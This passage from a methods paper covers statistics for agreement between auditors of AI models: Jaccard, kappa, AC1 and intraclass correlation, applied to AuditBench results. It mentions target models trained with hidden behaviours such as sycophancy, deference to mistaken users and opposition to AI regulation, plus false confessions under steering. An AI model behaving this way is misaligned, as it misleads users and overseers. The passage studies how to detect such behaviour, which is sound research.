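$$1 - \binom{40}{10} \Big/ \binom{50}{10} \approx 0.92.$$

With one random guess each, the probability would be 2%. Neither auditor knows anything about the model in either case.

A better measure for lists is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of entries the lists share by the number of different entries across both:

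$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index $J$ is 0 when two lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Two lists of ten that share four entries contain 16 different entries between them, so $J = 4/16 = 0.25$. Two lists of ten drawn at random from a pool of 50 share two entries on average, and two shared entries give $J = 2/18$, or about 0.11. Chance overlap therefore gives a low score here, but the index does not subtract it.

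The result still depends on the matching rule. Suppose Auditor 1 lists flattery, deference and self-promotion, and Auditor 2 lists sycophancy and self-promotion. Under a strict rule, self-promotion is the only match among four distinct entries, so $J = 1/4$. Under a loose rule, flattery and deference both count as sycophancy, so the lists are identical and $J = 1$. The researcher must decide in advance whether one broad entry can match several narrow ones.

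The Jaccard index also ignores the order of the guesses. If two auditors are both most confident about flattery but their other nine guesses all differ, they score only 1/19, or about 0.05. Reporting agreement on the most confident guess alongside the index would show that their top guesses match. Two empty lists need a separate rule because the formula would divide zero by zero. This would happen often in audits of clean models, where an empty list is the right answer.

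For three or more lists, Kim and colleagues offer a measure that gives partial credit. They had three language models explain the same features, split each explanation into phrases, and used software to group phrases with similar meanings. Each model's phrases share a total weight of 1, so a long explanation counts no more than a short one. If the phrases in group $k$ come from $n_k$ of the $N$ models and have a total weight of $W_k$, the overall score is

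$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{N - 1} W_k.$$

A phrase that only one model produced adds nothing to the score. To apply this to auditors, suppose the first of three reports flattery and deference, and the other two report only deference. The deference group has a weight of $0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5$ and includes all three auditors, so $S = 2.5/3$, or about 0.83. If the software groups flattery with deference, the score rises to 1. The software's similarity threshold is therefore also a matching rule, and is harder to inspect than a written one.

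### The same verdict for different reasons

Two auditors may report the same behaviour based on different evidence. Even a single judge can give the same verdict repeatedly and justify it differently each time. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models judge AI-written human resources documents, such as performance reviews. Each model answered the same yes-or-no questions about the same document 90 times, with the randomness setting at zero, and justified each answer.

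On average, a judge repeated its own verdict more than 99% of the time. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the number, quotation or claim from each one, grouped those that were nearly the same, and calculated the share in the largest group. When the question was whether a review stayed within 200 words, that share averaged about 19%, because the judges kept giving different word counts. When they had to find a particular phrase or count examples, the share was above 90%.

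These results describe how consistent each judge is with itself on office documents. They do not show how often different judges agree, or how judges would behave in an interpretability audit. A verdict can also be correct even if the judge's reasons for it change between runs. For example, if a text is under a 200-word limit, a judge that counts 185 words in one run and 192 in the next is right to pass it both times, although the consistent verdict is not evidence that the judge can count.

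Agreement between two auditors can be more convincing when they used different evidence. If one auditor questions a model and finds that it defers to mistaken users, and another reaches the same finding from an activation oracle's answers, each finding supports the other. If the second auditor relied instead on a confession the model made under honesty steering, their agreement is much weaker evidence, because such confessions are often false. A study that compares only the named behaviours would count both cases as a match.

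### The grader as another reader

In AuditBench, a language model applies the matching rule. It must reject vague observations and accept only a guess that strongly implies the true behaviour. The grader is judging text, much as the auditor does, so it can also make errors.

Some of these errors create disagreement. Suppose two auditors correctly identify the behaviour in every target model, and the grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct findings at random. The auditors' scores will match with a probability of

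$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

The auditors appear to disagree on 18% of the models, and all of that disagreement comes from the grader.

A lenient grader can hide disagreement by accepting "sycophancy" as a match for both flattery and deference. Even a perfect grader hides some disagreement if it only compares each finding with the model's actual behavior. If one auditor reports self-promotion and another reports invented citations in a model that does neither, both score zero, and counting matching scores would record that as agreement. A study of agreement therefore also has to compare the auditors' findings with each other.

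AuditBench's rule needs some changes before it can be used to compare two auditors' findings, because implication can hold in only one direction. A report that a model accepts false medical claims implies that it sometimes defers to users who are wrong, but the reverse does not hold. The direction is clear when one description is the known answer, but when both come from auditors, whoever adapts the rule must decide whether a narrow finding matches a broad one or whether each must imply the other.

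Two capable graders can also apply the same rule differently. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as their main grader, then had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade explanations of 250 features using the same evidence and scoring rules. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions about what a feature promotes, and on 80.4% of those about how this relates to what activates it. On the second kind of decision, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had matched the two human researchers 95.0% and 92.5% of the time in the sample of 40. So a grader can agree closely with a few people on a small sample and still produce different results from another grader.

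The most direct check is blind double grading, in which two graders assess the same sample of findings without knowing which auditor wrote them, which tools the auditor had, or what the other grader decided. At least one grader should be a person. If a second language model is used, it should preferably come from a different developer, since models from the same family may make the same mistakes. The sample should include many near misses, because graders will rarely disagree about findings that are obviously right or wrong.

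Two graders can easily lose their independence. Kim and colleagues built a reference set with labels from a language model and one of the researchers, who consulted the model's reasons before settling the final labels. Doing so can improve the labels, but the final labels are no longer an independent check on the model. Researchers who use two graders should record both sets of grades before anyone discusses them.

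The sample also has to be large enough. Liu and colleagues found agreement on 37 of 40 items, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 97% for the true rate. A sample of 40 can be enough to identify a bad grader, but it is too small to show that a good one is reliable enough to detect small differences between auditors.

Repeating the grading is another easy check. The AuditBench grader must quote the guess it counts as a match. If it passes the same list twice but quotes a different guess each time, it is reaching the same verdict for different reasons. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can verify exactly. In an audit, that would include checking that a list has no more than ten entries and that each quotation appears in the transcript.

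Researchers should write the matching rule before they see any findings. Otherwise, they could try several levels and report the one with the most agreement. The rule should specify the level, whether one broad finding can match several narrow ones, and how to treat overlapping triggers and empty lists. It should also include examples of matches and near misses. If double grading exposes a gap in the rule, the researchers should report how they amended it and regrade all the findings, including those the graders agreed on.

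## Kappa and other measures of agreement beyond chance

Once a matching rule has turned written findings into yes-or-no verdicts, we can count how often two auditors agree. The count is hard to interpret on its own, because two auditors who ignored the evidence would still sometimes agree by chance. Kappa and related measures adjust for chance agreement in different ways, so the same verdicts can score well on one measure and very poorly on another.

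### How much agreement chance produces

*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a text on medical statistics, describes a panel that judged whether a group of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If the reviewers had answered at random and each called half the operations appropriate, they would have agreed on 50%. If they had each called 80% appropriate at random, they would have agreed on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$, so the pair that agreed on 60% would have done worse than chance. A reader cannot tell how much agreement to expect by chance without knowing how often each reviewer said "appropriate".

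The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to deal with this problem. Suppose Auditor 1 flags a share $p_1$ of the target models and Auditor 2 flags a share $p_2$. If their verdicts are unrelated, they both flag a model with probability $p_1 p_2$ and both clear it with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

$$P_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

This leaves $1 - P_e$ as the most that the auditors could add by agreeing on everything. If $P_o$ is the share of models on which they did agree, they added $P_o - P_e$. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

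$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means that the auditors agreed on every model, 0 means that they agreed exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they agreed less often than that. Chance agreement is the agreement that their flag rates would produce if one auditor's verdict were no help in predicting the other's. Using it as a benchmark does not assume that the auditors were guessing.

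### Two tables with the same agreement

In this invented example, two auditors examine two sets of 50 target models. They agree on 40 models in each set and split the other ten evenly.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 1 |
| Only Auditor 1 flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only Auditor 2 flags | 5 | 5 |
| Both clear | 20 | 39 |

In the balanced set, each auditor flags 25 of the 50 models, so $P_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$ and

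$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60.$$

In the skewed set, each auditor flags only six, so $P_e = 0.12^2 + 0.88^2 = 0.7888$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.7888}{1 - 0.7888} \approx 0.05.$$

In the balanced set, the auditors would be expected to agree on 25 models by chance, and they agreed on 15 more than that. In the skewed set, the number expected by chance is 39.4, and they agreed on about half a model more. Each auditor flagged six models in the skewed set, so they could disagree on at most 12 and would have agreed on 38 even if they had never flagged the same one.

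Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990. Statisticians often call it the prevalence paradox because it appears when the condition raters look for is very rare or very common. Kappa depends directly on how often the auditors flag models, not on how many models are misaligned, though the two are usually correlated.

Whether this is a fault in kappa depends on what one wants to measure. The auditors give the same verdict on 80% of the models in both sets, which kappa obscures. But the sets do differ in how often the auditors flag the same models. In the balanced set, at least one auditor flags 30 models, and both flag 20 of them. In the skewed set, at least one flags 11, and both flag only one.

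Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems. They say these problems arise partly because any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as on the agreement rate. On this view, a low kappa for a rare condition is correct information. That seems right for most audits, because a developer who commissions two auditors mainly wants to know whether one would have flagged what the other did.

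### Auditors who flag at different rates

Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox. If Auditor 1 flags the model in all ten disagreements in the skewed set, Auditor 1 flags 11 models in total and Auditor 2 flags only one of those 11. They still agree on 40 models, but $P_e$ falls to $0.22 \times 0.02 + 0.78 \times 0.98 = 0.7688$, and kappa rises from 0.05 to 0.13 even though one auditor now flags eleven times as many models as the other. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, regard this as the opposite of what a measure of agreement should do.

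Byrt and colleagues proposed two indexes in 1993 that help to separate the effects. The prevalence index, $PI$, is the number of joint flags minus the number of joint clearances, divided by the number of models. It is 0 in the balanced set and −0.76 in the skewed set. The bias index, $BI$, is the difference between the two auditors' flag rates. Substituting both into the formula for chance agreement gives

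$$P_e = \frac{1 + PI^2 - BI^2}{2}.$$

An imbalance between joint flags and joint clearances therefore raises chance agreement and lowers kappa, while a difference between the auditors' flag rates lowers chance agreement and raises kappa. The second effect is small when the set is balanced. If the same auditor had raised the flag in all ten disagreements in the balanced set, kappa would rise only from 0.60 to 0.62.

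Different flag rates also limit how far auditors can agree. When one auditor flags 11 of the 50 models and the other flags one, they can agree on at most 40, so their kappa can be no higher than 0.13. They may still rank the models in the same order and apply different thresholds, as many mammogram readers seem to do, so a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that they have different ideas about which models are suspicious.

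An older measure, Scott's pi, calculates chance agreement from the average of the two flag rates instead of each auditor's own rate. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out the two formulas together. In this example pi stays at 0.05, so the auditors' different thresholds don't raise it, but it also doesn't show that the thresholds differ. Only the flag rates show that, and they take little space to report alongside kappa.

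### Proposed remedies

Statisticians have proposed several measures to replace kappa or to report alongside it. The table gives the main ones for the two invented sets. The last column shows roughly what the auditors would score in the skewed set if each flagged six models but their choices were unrelated.

| Measure | Balanced set | Skewed set | Skewed set, unrelated verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
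| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Positive agreement | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Negative agreement | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa is $2P_o - 1$, which is what Cohen's formula gives if chance agreement is always 50%. It is easy to calculate, and neither paradox affects it. But it adds no information to the observed agreement, and it no longer corrects for the high chance agreement that occurs when flags are rare. In the skewed set, unrelated verdicts would score 0.58.

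The statistician Kilem Gwet took a different approach with AC1. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some cases and in effect toss a coin for the others. Chance agreement then requires at least one rater to be tossing a coin, in which case the two agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts divide. If $\pi$ is the average flag rate, the estimate is $4\pi(1-\pi)$. Half of that is the chance agreement, $\gamma$:

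$$\gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi), \qquad AC1 = \frac{P_o - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}.$$

In the balanced set, $\gamma$ is 0.50 and AC1 equals kappa. In the skewed set, $\gamma$ is 0.2112 and AC1 is $0.5888/0.7888$, or about 0.75.

The case for AC1 is that its estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 50%, which keeps the measure close to the observed agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability coefficients* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, tested AC1 on diagnoses of personality disorders. Four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1, while their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1. Clinicians who see 88% agreement may well find 0.757 a more natural summary than 0.565.

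Vach and Gerke's main objection is to $\gamma$ itself. The expression $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same flag rate will disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given agreement rate, AC1 rises as flags become rarer, which is when agreement is easiest to get. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

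The skewed set has the same problem, since AC1 would still be 0.70 if the two auditors never flagged the same model. When few models are misaligned, AC1 is a poor guide to whether auditors find the same ones. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has some separate use, with its own scale for interpreting it.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B-statistic as another alternative. It squares the numbers of joint flags and joint clearances, adds the squares, and divides by the largest sum that the auditors' totals would allow if those totals matched. It is 0.64 in the balanced set and 0.77 in the skewed set. Unrelated verdicts in the skewed set would score 0.76, so the B-statistic has much the same weakness as AC1 here.

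Cicchetti and Feinstein's own solution was to report agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately. If $a$ is the number of models both auditors flag, $d$ the number both clear, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers that only one flags, then

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad \text{negative agreement} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}.$$

In the skewed set these are $2/12 \approx 0.17$ and $78/88 \approx 0.89$. A developer can use the first figure directly, since it means that when one auditor flags a model, the other also flags it about one time in six. The two figures also show that the auditors' overall agreement comes almost entirely from models that neither of them flagged.

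Neither positive nor negative agreement corrects for chance. When two auditors have the same flag rate but unrelated verdicts, positive agreement equals that rate, which is 0.12 in the skewed set. Applying Cohen's correction to positive agreement gives $(0.167 - 0.12)/(1 - 0.12) \approx 0.05$. Applying it to negative agreement also gives 0.05, and both results equal kappa. Positive agreement and kappa therefore don't conflict, and a reader who doubts a kappa of 0.05 can look at the positive agreement to see where it came from.

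A practical drawback is that researchers have to report two numbers instead of one, and Shankar and Bangdiwala note that they often don't. Publishing the four counts would be even better, since anyone can calculate all these measures from them.

### Moving from a test set to real audits

People who build test sets have good reason to include similar numbers of misaligned and clean models. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing positive and negative cases in a reliability study, because kappa falls as their numbers become unequal, even if percentage agreement stays the same. Misaligned models may be much rarer among the models developers submit for audit.

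Suppose two auditors each flag 90% of misaligned models and 10% of clean ones, and their errors are unrelated. They work the same way on both sets of models below.

| Measure | 50% of models misaligned | 2% of models misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Positive agreement | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Negative agreement | 0.82 | 0.90 |

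Kappa and positive agreement fall when misaligned models are rare, because most flags are then false alarms. When 2% of models are misaligned, 84% of each auditor's flags are on clean models, and two auditors with unrelated errors rarely flag the same clean model. A high kappa on a balanced test set is therefore no reason to expect a high kappa in practice.

Observed agreement and prevalence-adjusted kappa stay the same when prevalence changes in this example, but only because the auditors make mistakes equally often on misaligned and clean models. If they flagged 70% of misaligned models and 5% of clean ones, the same change would raise their observed agreement from 74% to 90%. Shankar and Bangdiwala varied the prevalence while holding sensitivity (the share of positive cases a rater flags) and specificity (the share of negative cases a rater clears) at levels between 60% and 95%. When both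 were 95%, every measure they studied depended on prevalence, though AC1 and the B-statistic did so less at extreme prevalences.

The figures most likely to carry over to other sets of models are each auditor's flagging rate and the two auditors' agreement rate, calculated separately for misaligned and clean models. Readers can combine these rates to calculate kappa for any share of misaligned models they think realistic. The rates for clean models require a test set that includes such models, and AuditBench has none. If two auditors flagged all 56 of its target models, chance agreement would be 1 and kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

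Even these separate rates might change. Real misalignment may be harder to spot than behaviour that researchers planted, and auditors who expect few problems may become slower to report them.

### Severity ratings and larger groups of auditors

Cohen's original kappa counts every disagreement equally, which makes it a poor fit for severity ratings. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit. Each pair of ratings $i$ and $j$ has a penalty $w_{ij}$, which is zero when the ratings match, and

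$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\, e_{ij}},$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the observed number of cases with that pair of ratings and $e_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. Linear weights make the penalty equal to the number of steps between the ratings. Quadratic weights square the number of steps.

Suppose two auditors rate the severity of 30 behaviours and each uses "low", "medium" and "high" ten times. They agree on 22, so ordinary kappa is 0.60. If the eight disagreements are all one step apart, kappa is 0.70 with linear weights and 0.80 with quadratic weights. If all eight are between "low" and "high", kappa is 0.40 with linear weights and 0.20 with quadratic weights. Because the weights affect kappa this much, researchers should choose them before they see the ratings.

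Cohen's kappa handles only two auditors. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups by counting the pairs of auditors who agree on each model. If three of five auditors flag a model and two clear it, three pairs agree that there is a problem and one pair agrees that there isn't, so agreement on that model is 4 pairs out of 10, or 0.40. The observed agreement, $P_o$, is the average of these proportions over all the models. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all verdicts, and the rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

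Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, recommend Fleiss' kappa for categories without an order, such as types of behaviour, when the same number of raters judge every case. It is unsuitable when verdicts are missing. With two auditors it reduces to Scott's pi, so it has the same problem with rare flags. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that this problem can affect every measure of this kind. Because an overall figure may hide the problem within one category, the paper advises also calculating kappa for each category. In an audit with the categories "sycophancy", "deception" and "no problem", this could show that nearly all the agreement was on "no problem".

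Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of auditors and with categories, ratings or numerical scores. It also allows missing verdicts, which is useful because it may be too expensive for every auditor to examine every target model. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two findings, so alpha can also handle lists of guesses, for example by using one minus the Jaccard index as the distance. Geijer and colleagues warn that alpha does not distinguish auditors who are consistently stricter from auditors who differ at random. Intraclass correlation can, for numerical scores.

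### A match rate and a correlation

Some studies report agreement as a match rate or a correlation, and the two can look very different for the same raters. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, reports a 97.3% match rate between humans and a language model, but a correlation of 0.74 between their scores.

The scores measure how well a written description captures a feature. One language model describes the feature after seeing 15 texts that activate it. Another, GPT-5-mini, reads the description and predicts which of 15 new texts will activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions. Three human annotators repeated both steps for 30 features, so each wrote 30 descriptions and made 450 predictions.

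The match rate is the share of individual predictions on which an annotator and GPT-5-mini agreed. On average, they disagreed on about 12 of 450. The correlation uses scores and measures whether the annotator and the model did well on the same features. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators. The annotator with the highest match rate, 97.8%, had a correlation of only 0.74.

A high match rate can occur with a moderate correlation. Twelve disagreements can affect at most 12 features, so at least 18 of the 30 would have had identical predictions. But each disagreement shifts the annotator's score for that feature by 1/15, or about 0.07, relative to the model's. Average scores for the sparse autoencoders in the paper were mostly about 0.92, and if the individual features' scores were also clustered near the top, differences of 0.07 could change their ranking.

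Neither figure corrects for chance. Calculating kappa from the match rate also requires knowing how many texts each predictor marked as active. Kappa would be about 0.95 if both marked half of them, but about 0.31 if both marked only 2%. In the paper's sample task for a feature about round shapes, five of the 15 texts describe something round or circular. If both predictors typically marked that share of texts as active, kappa would be about 0.94, so chance probably doesn't explain much of the match.

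The correlation does not measure agreement. Geijer and colleagues point out that two raters can have a near-perfect correlation and still agree poorly. If an annotator scored every feature exactly 0.2 below the model, the correlation would be 1 and the scores would never match. Jin and colleagues wanted to compare average scores between training methods, and the match rate is reassuring for that purpose. The 0.74 matters more to someone who wants to know which individual features had good descriptions.

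### Verbal labels for kappa

Researchers often use Landis and Koch's 1977 scale to describe kappa values in words. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents it alongside Altman's 1991 adaptation.

Landis and Koch's scale for kappa and Altman's version of it both divide the range from 0 to 1 into five bands, each 0.2 wide. Landis and Koch label the bands, from lowest to highest, "slight", "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect", and they call any kappa below 0 "poor". Altman keeps "fair" and "moderate" but calls the lowest band "poor" and the top two "good" and "very good".

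Landis and Koch did not derive the boundaries in their kappa scale from experiment or theory. They acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but recommended the scale as a useful guide. A kappa of 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 is "substantial", but that difference should not change a developer's decision. The same kappa may be good enough for choosing which models to examine further but far too low for deciding whether to release one.

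The labels are especially misleading when researchers apply them to other measures. In the skewed set, the scale would label the same verdicts "slight" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. Wongpakaran and colleagues used the scale for both measures, so the same diagnoses from one pair of raters counted as "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Accuracy of owner-reported diagnoses for dogs enrolled in the Dog Aging Project*, a more recent study, compared owners' reports with veterinary records and treated any kappa or AC1 value above 0.60 as substantial agreement. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should use the scale for AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa and often much higher.

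### How little ten target models can establish

Any label is also premature if the kappa comes from too few models. An approximate standard error, which treats the chance agreement as known, is

$$SE(\kappa) = \frac{1}{1-P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of target models. For the balanced set of 50 this gives 0.11, and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.82. The data are compatible with everything from "fair" to "almost perfect" agreement.

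With ten models in the same proportions, both auditors would flag four, both would clear four, and they would disagree on two. Kappa would again be 0.60, but the formula gives an interval from 0.10 to 1.10. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so the approximation fails here. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives an interval of about 49% to 94% for the true agreement rate. If chance agreement is 50%, that corresponds to a kappa between −0.02 and 0.89. Ten models are therefore too few to distinguish auditors who agree no more than chance predicts from auditors who agree almost perfectly. Even if the two auditors agreed on all ten, the interval would extend down to a kappa of about 0.44.

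Kappa is even less stable when flags are rare. If Auditor 2 also flagged one of the models that only Auditor 1 had flagged in the skewed set, kappa would rise from 0.05 to 0.20. The same change in the balanced set would raise it from 0.60 to 0.64.

Fleiss' kappa can be used for groups of auditors, but Gwet's *Large-sample variance of Fleiss' generalized kappa* shows that the standard error researchers usually report for it is not valid for confidence intervals. Geijer and colleagues recommend bootstrapping instead. A computer draws target models at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size, and then calculates kappa. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. It must draw each model with all its verdicts, because verdicts on the same model are not independent of each other.

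Medical researchers often plan for this uncertainty. In *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, the investigators calculated that they needed 59 cases to test kappa against 0.50 with 90% power. An audit study would need about 246 target models to estimate a kappa of 0.60 to within 0.10, even in a balanced set.

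That is far more than the 56 target models in AuditBench, which are also unlikely to provide 56 independent measurements of agreement. Each behaviour appears in four models, and two auditors who both recognise it will probably agree on all four, so a confidence interval that treats the models as independent is likely to be too narrow. Resampling whole behaviours in the bootstrap would account for this, but it would leave only 14 units to resample.

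## Repeat runs of one AI auditor and runs of different auditors

The same auditor can reach a different finding on a second attempt, so some disagreement between audits does not come from differences between auditors. Researchers can rarely measure this variation in people, who remember the first attempt, but they can restart an AI agent and repeat the same audit as often as their budget allows.

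Restarting also lets researchers repeat a whole study after a mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the training pairs for AuditBench's KTO models had a user's message where the model's reply should have been, and that these models had learned to make up user messages. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment, which meant 11,648 audits (56 × 13 × 16). The current version of the paper gives the new results, which differ from those in a March 2026 blog post.

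Restarting an AI auditor does not remove what it learned in training. The AuditBench behaviours are public, so a model trained after their publication may have learned the answers.

### Sixteen audits of one target model

The fault in the KTO data did not affect the SFT-trained model that learned scepticism about AI regulation from synthetic documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's success on this model over 16 runs depended heavily on the tool it used.

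| Tool condition | Successful runs out of 16 | Pairs of runs with the same outcome | Pairs in which both runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 | 87.5% | 0% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Activation oracle | 14 | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The last two columns follow from the counts. Sixteen runs form 120 pairs, and if $s$ of them succeed, the share of pairs with the same outcome is

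$$\frac{\binom{s}{2} + \binom{16-s}{2}}{\binom{16}{2}}.$$

With the sparse autoencoder, this is $(28 + 28)/120$, or 46.7%, about what we would expect if the auditor had an even chance of success in each run on this target model.

With both chat alone and scaffolded prefilling, 87.5% of pairs matched, but the auditor was nearly always wrong with chat alone and nearly always right with scaffolded prefilling. By itself, the match rate doesn't show whether the auditor was right.

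Matching outcomes can also overstate how far the runs agreed on content, because two failed runs may name entirely different behaviours. With chat alone, all 105 matching pairs are pairs of failures, and if those 15 failed runs had nothing in common, their agreement on content would be zero. With scaffolded prefilling, all 105 matching pairs are pairs of successes, so both lists in each pair include the opposition to regulation.

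Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For 8 successes, Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 72%. The intervals for 14 and 15 successes overlap almost completely, so these counts do not show that scaffolded prefilling is better than an activation oracle on this target model.

### One auditor observed sixteen times

These 16 runs all come from one auditor, Haiku, so they should not be counted as the findings of 16 auditors. The runs differ because Haiku's choices and the target model's replies vary at random, but they all depend on the same training, instructions and assumptions about what a hidden behaviour might be. A thousand more runs would measure Haiku's success rate very precisely, but they would not show how often another model or a person would succeed.

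Repeat runs can understate the variation within one auditor. In the Petri condition, for example, all 16 runs on a target model had the same 50 saved conversations to read. If those conversations missed the behaviour by chance, every run would be at the same disadvantage. Measuring this source of variation would require generating new conversations for each run.

Repeat runs are most useful when there are at least two auditors, because they show how much disagreement to expect without any real difference between them. Suppose that Auditor 1 finds a behaviour with probability $p_1$ and Auditor 2 with probability $p_2$, independently on every run. Two runs of Auditor 1 have different outcomes with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$, and the same formula with $p_2$ applies to Auditor 2. One run of each has different outcomes with probability

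$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1).$$

Subtracting the average within-auditor disagreement from the between-auditor disagreement leaves exactly $(p_1 - p_2)^2$, which is the between-auditor variation for that target model.

In a hypothetical case, two auditors each find the behaviour in half of their runs. Any two runs then disagree half the time, whether they come from the same auditor or different ones, so the auditors are interchangeable on this model. If instead one auditor finds the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs and the other in 1 of 16, two runs disagree about 12% of the time when they come from the same auditor and about 88% of the time when they come from different ones. Most of the disagreement between the auditors comes from the choice of auditor. A developer who commissions one run from each auditor and gets conflicting findings cannot tell which case applies.

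### The intraclass correlation

When auditors give scores, such as a severity from 0 to 10, researchers can measure reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variance in the scores into components and reports the share that comes from differences between target models. The two-way form treats the score that auditor $j$ gives to target model $i$ as a sum:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + t_i + a_j + e_{ij}.$$

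Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $t_i$ is how far the target model lies from it, $a_j$ is how severe or lenient the auditor is in general, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If the variances of these terms are $\sigma_t^2$, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then

$$ICC_{\text{two-way}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

The one-way form has a single term for all the variation within a target model, with variance $\sigma_w^2$:

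$$ICC_{\text{one-way}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

The two-way form requires the same auditors to score every target model. The one-way form suits studies in which different auditors score different models. It also suits repeat runs of one auditor, because the third run on one model does not correspond to the third run on another.

Suppose Auditor 1 gives three target models severities of 2, 5 and 8, and Auditor 2 gives them 4, 7 and 10. The two-way analysis estimates $\sigma_t^2 = 9$, $\sigma_a^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0$, so the ICC is $9/11$, or 0.82. It also shows that the auditors differ only because Auditor 2 always scores two points higher. The one-way analysis gives $8/10$, or 0.80, and cannot show where the disagreement comes from. Another two-way version leaves $\sigma_a^2$ out of the formula and gives 1, which is appropriate if only the ranking of the models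 matters. Anyone who reports an ICC should therefore say which version they used.

With one run per auditor and target model, $e_{ij}$ combines two sources of variation. An auditor may have particular trouble with one kind of model, or the run may have gone badly by chance. Repeating runs with the same auditor and target model separates the two.

### Why one target model is not enough

The AuditBench counts for the model that opposes AI regulation cannot be used to estimate any version of the ICC, because the formula requires the variance between target models and these counts cover only one. More runs on that model would still estimate only $\sigma_w^2$.

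Kappa fails for a similar reason. When two auditors each give one verdict on one model, kappa is undefined if they agree and zero if they disagree.

Pairing the repeat runs of two auditors does not give a useful kappa. Suppose each auditor finds the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, and a researcher pairs their runs in order. The pairing is arbitrary, so the expected agreement is $(15/16)^2 + (1/16)^2$, or about 88%. Chance agreement is the same, so the expected kappa is zero even though both auditors nearly always find the behaviour.

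Studying more target models solves this only if the models differ. Suppose an auditor succeeds with probability $p_i$ on target model $i$, and we score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The one-way ICC for a single run is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average success rate. If the auditor succeeds 15 times in 16 on half of the models and once in 16 on the rest, the ICC is 0.77. If it succeeds 15 times in 16 on every model, the ICC is zero, although two runs would still have the same outcome 88% of the time. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the set of models as well as on the auditor.

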